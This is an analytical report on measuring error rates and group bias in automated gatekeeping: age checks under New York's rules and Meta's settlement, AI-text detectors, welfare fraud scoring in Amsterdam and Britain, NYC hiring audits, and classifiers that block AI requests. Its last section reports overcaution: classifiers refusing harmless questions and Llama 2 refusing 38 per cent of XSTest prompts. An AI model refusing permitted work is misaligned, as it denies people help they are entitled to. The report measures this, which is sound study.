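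New York's rules and the settlement's limits for purchased methods would admit almost the same number of minors, but New York is stricter for younger teenagers and looser for 17-year-olds. New York's attorney general joined the settlement, so Instagram and Facebook will presumably have to meet both sets of limits there. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes this possibility. A method at New York's ceilings for 16- and 17-year-olds would admit an average of 11.5 per cent across equal numbers of each, which is above Meta's limit of 10 per cent. To meet both sets of limits, a method that admits 8 per cent of 16-year-olds could admit at most 12 per cent of 17-year-olds.

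The settlement makes the looser limits for Meta's own methods harder to exploit by treating anything Meta builds or acquires as a purchased method if it works in the same way as a product on the market, such as a face-based age estimator. The looser limits therefore apply mainly to methods that only Meta can run, perhaps based on how people use their accounts. Meta also has a reason to buy methods. According to ComplexDiscovery, it gets a presumption of compliance when it relies on a certified purchased method and runs it at the settings the tester used, but not when it relies on its own methods.

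The settlement's error rate excludes circumvention, so it could leave out a large share of the minors who get in. Suppose 1,000 people aged 16 or 17 take a face check. The software misjudges 80 of them, and another 120 get through by using an older friend's face. The error rate under the settlement is 8 per cent, although 20 per cent got through. To address circumvention, the settlement separately requires Meta to limit the number of attempts and to monitor adult accounts for signs that the holder is a minor, but it gives no detection rate like New York's 98 per cent.

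The limits also leave out children under 13, so a 12-year-old whom Meta mistakes for a 14-year-old doesn't count towards them. For under-13s, Meta must develop a new detection model and set itself an annual target for removing accounts. Like the Australian account totals, a removal target is a weaker test than an error rate.

Under Meta's settlement with the states, an accredited third party must test every age-check method annually, and an independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff oversees the rest of the agreement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) presents the auditor as one of the states' main gains. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta’s new rules for kids* quotes qualified praise for the age checks, offered "because it has measurement".

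Meta must give people who say it has misjudged them as minors a "clear and conspicuous" way to appeal. It must decide appeals in a "timely manner" and give its reasons. The clause sets no specific deadline, and delay can be the main harm, as the earlier examples of appeals showed.

### How an average hides a group

Both documents set separate error limits for minors of different ages, but not by race, sex or disability. None of the certification tests that Inside Privacy lists is applied separately to those groups either. A method can therefore comply even if it performs badly for one of them.

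Suppose a purchased method wrongly admits 1.5 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds in group A, who make up four-fifths of the test sample, and 9 per cent in group B, who make up the rest. The average is

0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 9% = 3%

The method meets Meta's limit exactly, although children in group B are six times as likely to get in as children in group A. Whether a method passes also depends on whom the tester recruits.

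| Group B's share of the sample | Average rate | Result against a 3% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | Pass |
| 20% | 3.0% | Pass |
| 40% | 4.5% | Fail |

The tester who tries hardest to include group B fails the product, so a vendor who understands this has a reason to prefer a tester who makes less effort.

When New York's rules were still a proposal, NYC Health Department (2025) warned that a method could meet the 15 per cent ceiling for 17-year-olds overall while admitting a much higher share of one sex or ethnic group, and asked the state to prevent this. The final rules have the same ceilings.

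In NIST's results, innovatrics-001 at a threshold of 25 has an average error rate well below New York's ceiling for 17-year-olds, but its rate for East African girls is 17 per cent, which is above the ceiling. If the vendor lowered its threshold because the average left room to do so, the rate for those girls would rise further.

The most direct remedy is to apply the ceiling to each group's error rate. That takes a much larger sample, because each group needs enough people at each age. An easier step is to require certifiers to publish the number of people tested and the number of errors for each group, without setting a limit for each group. Buyers could then see which products make more errors for some groups, and regulators would learn what limit is achievable before they set one.

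### No limit on refusing adults

A method that refused everyone would meet every limit on wrongful admissions in both documents. Neither New York nor Meta's settlement sets a maximum for how many adults a method may refuse, though New York at least requires certifiers to measure the number.

Regulators justify limiting only one error by pointing to platforms' incentives. New York's Attorney General argued that platforms already want as many adults as possible to prove their age, so the rules needn't force them to. This argument has some merit, because people spend longer on personalised feeds, and platforms lose that extra time when adults are restricted to the version for minors. Without a ceiling on how many minors are misclassified as adults, platforms would have the same incentive to let minors through. Adults whom New York's rules wrongly restrict also keep access to the platform and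 can appeal.

Rescorla and Cooper reply that platforms also have to pay for extra age-check methods and for helping users through them, so some platforms will exclude people who are expensive to check. They collected evidence on how often young adults can't prove their age by each method.

| Method | Adults who can't prove their age this way |
|---|---|
| Face, Yoti's software in the Australian trial | 53% at 18, 50% at 19, 32% at 20, 11% at 21, none from 22 |
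| Email address, Verifymy's own figures | Ages 18 to 24: 11% of men, 18% of women. Ages 25 to 29: 25% of men, 23% of women |
| Government photo ID, 2020 US survey | 15% at 18 to 19, 4% at 20 to 24, 5% at 25 to 29 |

If failing the face check and having no ID were unrelated, about 8 per cent of 18-year-olds would be unable to prove their age by either method. The share could be as high as 15 per cent. Nobody has measured it, which is a good argument for testing the methods together. Rescorla and Cooper proposed a "collective maximum failure rate", a limit on the share of users who can't prove their age by any of the methods a platform offers. They left the number to the Attorney General because they thought too few platforms had used age checks to provide the evidence needed to set it. The final rules don't include such a limit.

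The incentive argument is weakest for small groups. If a platform wrongly refuses 30 per cent of a group that makes up 2 per cent of its adult users, 0.6 per cent of its adult users lose full access. Fixing the problem may cost the platform more than it would gain from restoring their access, while people in the group face a serious barrier. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by ComplexDiscovery, wrote in 2025 that face-based age estimation is more likely to misclassify people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities that affect their appearance. People in these groups who lack suitable documents also have trouble with the fallback.

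The harm is also greater under Meta's settlement than under New York's rules. Adults whom Meta misclassifies as teenagers get a two-hour daily limit and no access to their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., and by default only a parent can lift these restrictions. EFF sees little concern in the settlement for people misclassified this way, but it objects more to checking everyone's age at all, which it regards as a threat to anonymity and privacy. A ceiling on refusals wouldn't address that objection, and it could make privacy worse if platforms met it by collecting more data about each adult.

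### Duties without numbers in Britain and Europe

Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites that show pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children. The regulator, Ofcom, sets four criteria for these checks in its guidance: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Fairness means that the method avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes, so unlike New York's ceilings, the British test explicitly covers group differences. But it sets no maximum for any error rate or gap between groups. Ofcom also expects services to deal with circumvention methods that children can easily find and would probably use, which is close to what Rescorla and Cooper want for New York.

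Without numerical error limits, two sites with very different error rates can both describe their checks as highly effective. Biometric Update's *New York’s proposed age assurance rules ‘clearest and smartest’ to emerge* says the British legislation lacks minimum performance levels. After New York published its final rules, the same outlet argued that British and European regulators would have to define "highly effective" statistically, and reported that Ofcom was already refining its definition.

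The international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1, covers parity of outcomes, meaning whether a system's error rates are similar across groups, but it too sets no limit on the difference. New York's rules accept certification against this standard, IEEE 2089.1 or an equivalent. Certification may therefore indirectly involve some analysis by group, but a large difference between groups wouldn't breach a limit.

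The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. They must also examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for the specific groups it will be used on. This comes closer than either American text to requiring error rates by group, although "appropriate" leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

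The Act's high-risk list includes searching for a face among many, but excludes one-to-one checks that only confirm people are who they claim to be. It would therefore cover a police watchlist search but probably not a courier's selfie check. Facial age estimation is less clear, because the list also includes systems that categorise people by protected attributes inferred from their bodies, and European discrimination law protects age in some settings. The duties for listed systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

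The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, relied on this duty when he challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the duty by never trying to satisfy itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex.

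The force lost because it hadn't checked whether the software was biased. The court didn't find that it was, and there was no clear evidence of bias. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found that understandable, but held that the force still had its own duty to check. It also rejected the argument that the force met this duty by having an officer look at every match before anyone acted on it.

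The force had offered figures on the sex and ethnicity of people who triggered alerts. The court recognized that these couldn't settle the question, because the force didn't know the make-up of the much larger crowd whose images it had deleted. The same denominator is missing for the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts.

The duty doesn't bind an ordinary shop or a social media company, and it sets no limit on the gap in error rates between groups. A police force that measures a large gap may still comply if it considers the gap properly and records good reasons for going ahead.

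## Applying the method to other gatekeeping AI

A tester with enough documents can count a face check's errors, because the documents can establish a visitor's date of birth or whether a courier is the account holder. Other automated gates are used for tasks where the right answer is harder to establish, such as estimating a user's age from what she watches, labeling an essay as AI-written, picking benefit claims for a fraud check, ranking job applicants or blocking a question to a chatbot. How much of an audit transfers to these systems depends mainly on how much of the truth the auditor can find out.

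### Age predicted from behaviour

Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* lists some of the signals ChatGPT uses to predict age: how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. YouTube relies on watch histories. According to Ortutay, Instagram uses posts about birthdays or school, likes, friends and login times, and Meta's software also analyzes photographs for cues such as height and bone structure.

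Every user has a true age, so an auditor can still measure wrongful admissions and refusals at the threshold, separately for each age. The companies publish much less. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes the protections for teenagers and the selfie check for misjudged adults. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have published error rates by sex, ethnicity, language or disability. Meta's settlement sets error limits for its own models by age band only. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's system has wrongly caught "countless" accounts owned by adults, which suggests a problem but gives no rate.

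Error rates could plausibly differ between groups, though only an audit could confirm this. Ortutay explains that someone who is offline during school hours is likely to be of school age, but nurses and warehouse workers may be offline then too. Adults who like cartoons or video games may resemble teenagers. An accent could affect the estimate if a system analysed voices, and short, simple sentences written by someone new to English might affect it too. When a family shares an account, the software estimates a single age from several people's activity. If poorer families share devices more often, their adults will face more age checks. The auditor also has to decide which age counts as correct when an account belongs to a mother but her son mostly uses it.

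Errors may also spread between accounts. Under the settlement, when Meta removes a user it has identified as under 13, it will check the ages of that user's friends. One mistaken removal could lead to several unnecessary checks in the same family or community, so a margin of error that treats those accounts as independent will be too narrow.

According to OpenAI, predictions can change over time, and an adult's account may move to the teenage version after months of normal use. The chance of an error grows with repeated predictions, as it does with retries. If an adult had an independent 1 per cent chance of being misclassified at each of 12 monthly updates, the chance of at least one misclassification in a year would be 11 per cent. Operators should report the share of adults whose accounts they restrict at least once in a year, as well as the single-day error rate.

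New test accounts are of little use here because they have no history to analyse. The auditor needs volunteers who already use the service and are willing to prove their age once. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the operator has a predicted age for every user, so it can compare the two groups' predictions and weight the results accordingly. The audit should then follow adults misjudged as minors through the selfie check, because a 19-year-old with a younger teenager's habits may also look young, in which case both methods will misjudge her age.

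### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text controls access when a college uses it to decide whose essays to accept. A teacher usually can't establish who wrote an essay, but a tester can collect writing that is certainly human, either from supervised exams or from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The best-known test, now mostly of historical interest, is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61 per cent of them as AI-written, compared with about 5 per cent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each word. People with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable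 words, so these detectors were more likely to label their writing as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12 per cent.

Ninety-one essays were enough to show a gap this large. If a single detector flagged 56 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share flagged would be 51 to 71 per cent. But the two sets of essays came from people of different ages doing different tasks, so the writers' first language may not explain the whole gap.

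In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS made a closer comparison, using essays that native and non-native speakers wrote for the same graduate admissions test. Their detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. They had built the detectors for that test, so the result shows that developers can avoid the bias, but not that a commercial product does. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded to the 2023 study by reporting its own false positive rates, which were 1.4 per cent for English learners and 1.3 per cent for native speakers on texts of at least 300 words. The gap was larger for shorter texts, so an audit should report results by length.

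*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, sets a maximum false positive rate and then compares how much AI text each detector catches. This is the same approach as choosing an age threshold from a tolerable error rate. They found that a detector from Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5 per cent and still catch nearly all AI text. They mainly compare kinds of text, such as news and reviews, so colleges still need a test that compares groups of writers.

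A student who submits 40 essays over a degree, each with an independent 1.4 per cent chance of a false accusation, has a 43 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once. The same students may also be accused repeatedly, so an auditor should count the students accused as well as the essays. Essays that a student wrote and an AI then corrected need a separate category, and their label depends on the college's rules.

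### When officials check only the suspicious cases

A benefits office learns whether a claim was correct only if someone investigates it. Similarly, a lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it approves the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose software scores 10,000 claims, of which 500 are incorrect. It flags 1,000, and investigators find that 200 of those are incorrect. Precision is 20 per cent, which is reliable because investigators checked every flagged claim. The other 300 incorrect claims are among the 9,000 that the software didn't flag. If caseworkers check 100 of those 9,000 on a hunch and find 20 incorrect ones, the office's records will contain 220 known incorrect claims, of which the software missed 20. The true miss rate is 60 per cent (300 of 500), but the rate calculated from the records is 9 per cent (20 of 220).

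The remedy, as at an age gate, is to check a random sample of the cases the software let through. A sample of 900 unflagged claims would contain about 30 incorrect ones, which gives the right total of 300.

Selective checking can also create a gap between groups. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 5 per cent of claims in each are incorrect. The office checks 500 random claims from A and 2,000 from B, and finds 25 incorrect claims in A and 100 in B. If developers train new software on these records as if every unchecked claim were correct, the software will rate group B as four times as risky, and the office will then check group B even more.

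### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses Smart Check, the city's system for scoring welfare applications. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, none of them explicitly gender or ethnicity. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

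The journalists obtained totals for each group and calculated several measures for the original version. The last column below shows the non-Dutch rate divided by the Dutch rate.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
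| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |

The city used the second row to test fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable aim, but an honest applicant will care more about the third row, where the gap is wider. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones counted as needing investigation. A smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants could therefore be wrongly flagged, so dividing by all applicants shrinks the gap. The city also admitted that the label "needs investigating" was open to interpretation.

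Non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged, so the developers reweighted the training data, which weakened the link between nationality and suspicion. They gave more weight to Western applicants who needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who didn't, and less weight to the others. In a new test on the earlier applications, the nationality gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

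The city then used the new version on live applications from June to August 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old method. The city shelved the project that November.

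A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam differs on several points. It dates the pilot from April to August and reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to test because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody applied both methods to the same applications. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis, because with two groups of equal size, distinguishing a 22 per cent gap from chance takes about 200 wrongful flags in each, and a pilot of a few months may not have produced that many.

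The threshold was probably too low, as Lighthouse Reports also concludes. More than half of the applications in the training data needed investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities when half of the cases needed investigating. In a population where 7 per cent do, the odds for an application scoring 0.56 are

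(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096

or a probability of about 9 per cent. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of needless investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the new gaps between groups.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to score these requests for fraud risk, and an employee decides on the riskiest ones. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department later published a fuller version, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March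 2025.

Parts of the design are good. DWP mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests with the high-risk ones, and it doesn't show employees the score or tell them that the software made the referral. This reduces the temptation to defer to the software. DWP could also use the random cases to calculate a miss rate for each group, but it hasn't published these rates.

It published two ratios for each group instead. The first compares how often the software referred the group's requests, and the second how often those referrals were correct, meaning that an employee refused the advance. Together they show how often people in a group were wrongly referred relative to the comparison group:

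R × (1 − cP) ÷ (1 − P)

R is the referral ratio, c is the ratio of correct referrals, and P is the share of referrals in the comparison group that were correct. DWP doesn't disclose P, so the last column uses an assumed value of 20 per cent.

| Group | Compared with | Referred (R) | Referral correct (c) | Wrongly referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
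| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

DWP calls a result good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. The result for couples passes that test, even though the software referred couples almost as often as single claimants and the referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. The result for 16- to 24-year-olds also passes, although honest claimants in that group faced about 1.6 times as many wrongful referrals as people aged 35 to 44. For non-UK nationals, the last column is at least 2.27 whatever the value of P.

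People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. DWP advises caution because this oldest group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. DWP withheld the referral rates, but no group's rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the ratio means the software referred at most about 2 per cent of requests from people aged 35 to 44.

DWP also reports that the software is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, which it describes as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed 2. The figure is possible only if DWP sampled the same fraction of each type or weighted the results. In that case, precision is 2.9 times the share of all requests that employees would refuse as fraudulent. DWP estimates that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the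 £800 million it advanced, or at most 7.5 per cent. If a similar share of requests is fraudulent, at most about 22 per cent of referrals are correct, and roughly four in five concern honest people.

This estimate is rough because it uses amounts of money instead of numbers of requests and relies on fraud that DWP can't measure well. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) reports no formal programme of random enquiries into advances. DWP could settle the matter by publishing results from its own random sample. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that employees refused about 7,000 requests over three years after the software flagged them, saving less than £5 million.

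The label can also be wrong, because an honest person who can't produce the right document may be refused, and DWP will count the referral as correct. If non-UK nationals have more trouble with documents, their ratio of 0.97 makes the software look better than it is. The median delay for people who were referred and then approved was one day, but that figure doesn't show the longest waits and leaves out honest people whose requests employees refused.

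Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP analysed. DWP compares claimants by a characteristic such as ethnicity only if at least 70 per cent of the claimants in a group have given usable answers about it, and too few of those flagged by the software had done so. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, warned that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That goes too far, because DWP could survey a sample of claimants or publish the range of possible gaps between groups, given the missing answers.

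The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports assurances, based partly on classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Other inputs can still be correlated with nationality, so these assurances don't account for the referral ratio of 2.27.

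DWP decided to keep using the software but retrain it. In July it sent the Public Accounts Committee an effectiveness assessment, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October a member of parliament asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none, on the grounds that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. DWP is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Publishing the number of people scored, flagged and found at fault in each group would let outsiders calculate all of these rates.

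### Hiring tools in New York City

Employers who use software to screen job applicants can rarely check its decisions against a known correct answer. Whether someone deserves an interview is a judgement, and the employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, avoids the problem by requiring audits of selection rates instead of error rates. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, though American regulators have long treated one below four-fifths as a warning sign.

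Impact ratios leave out who was qualified, so they aren't error rates. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply, and we assume we know which of them could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Selected | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified people selected | 90 | 10 |
| Qualified people rejected | 55% | 95% |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet the tool rejects nearly every qualified person in group B. A lottery would also have a ratio of about 1. A low ratio, meanwhile, might reflect a real difference in experience between the two applicant pools. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify which error the tool makes.

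When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the city's rules require auditors to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves, with group B's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. At the median, the impact ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, the ratio is about 0.60. A tool can therefore pass an audit at the median but fall below four-fifths at the threshold the employer uses.

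Few employers have published audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with the required notices to applicants. The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide its tool is exempt, so the published ratios are probably better than average. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

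### Classifiers that block requests to AI models

AI companies use classifiers to block requests for dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon. A wrongful refusal here means that the classifier blocked a harmless question. Reviewers can read the question but may disagree about whether it was harmless.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, reports that classifiers built by the AI company Anthropic increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real conversations. A successor published in 2026 had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic. These are averages over all users. If all of the successor's refusals fell on the 1 in 200 users who work in biology, and they sent a typical number of requests, it would refuse 10 per cent of their requests.

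Profession may matter more than demographic group for this kind of gatekeeping, because toxicologists and security engineers routinely ask questions that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, includes 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. Newer models should do much better. XSTest also uses deliberately difficult questions, so the figure does not estimate how often models refuse in ordinary use.

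Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting offensive language was up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The human labels in the training data had a similar bias, which shrank when the researchers told the labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in. A test that treated the original labels as correct would therefore have missed part of the bias. The study is a reason to test whether today's chatbots refuse speakers of this dialect more often, but it doesn't show that they do.

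Such a test is easier to run on text than on faces. The tester can write each harmless request in two dialects or languages, have fluent speakers confirm that the meaning is the same, and count the cases where the classifier blocks only one version. To compare professions, testers would have to collect real questions from people at work. A random sample of traffic is too small for either purpose. If 2 per cent of 5,000 sampled conversations are in a certain language, finding no wrongful refusals in those 100 conversations would only show that the rate is probably below 3 per cent.

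### Which practices transfer

In the table, "whole" means that an auditor can use the practice much as for a face check.

| Practice | Age from behaviour | AI text detectors | Welfare fraud scoring | Hiring tools | Request classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the threshold | Whole: a sample of users can prove their age | With changes: mixed human and AI text needs its own category | With changes: someone must check unflagged claims at random | Not at all: nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed | With changes: reviewers must first agree on what is harmful |
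| Fixed threshold across groups | Whole: test at the live setting | Whole: test at the live setting | Whole: test at the live setting | With changes: the cut-off varies by vacancy | Whole: test at the live setting |
| Base rate statement | Whole: verified users give an estimate | With changes: AI use varies by course and is hard to observe | With changes: only random checks can supply it | Not at all: "qualified" has no agreed count | With changes: harmful requests may be too rare for a random sample |
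| Matched test population | With changes: volunteers need real account histories | Whole: compare the same task and length | Whole: use new claims, not past investigations | With changes: compare applicants for the same job | With changes: add rare languages and specialist work |
| Intervals | With changes: linked accounts aren't independent | Whole: count writers as well as essays | With changes: weight the random checks | Whole: selection ratios need them too | Whole: count users as well as requests |
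| End-to-end outcome | Whole: include adults who never verify | Whole: follow accusations to the final ruling | Whole: include delays and refusals for lack of documents | With changes: follow each stage, but a job offer doesn't prove the decision right | With changes: users may rephrase or leave without appealing |
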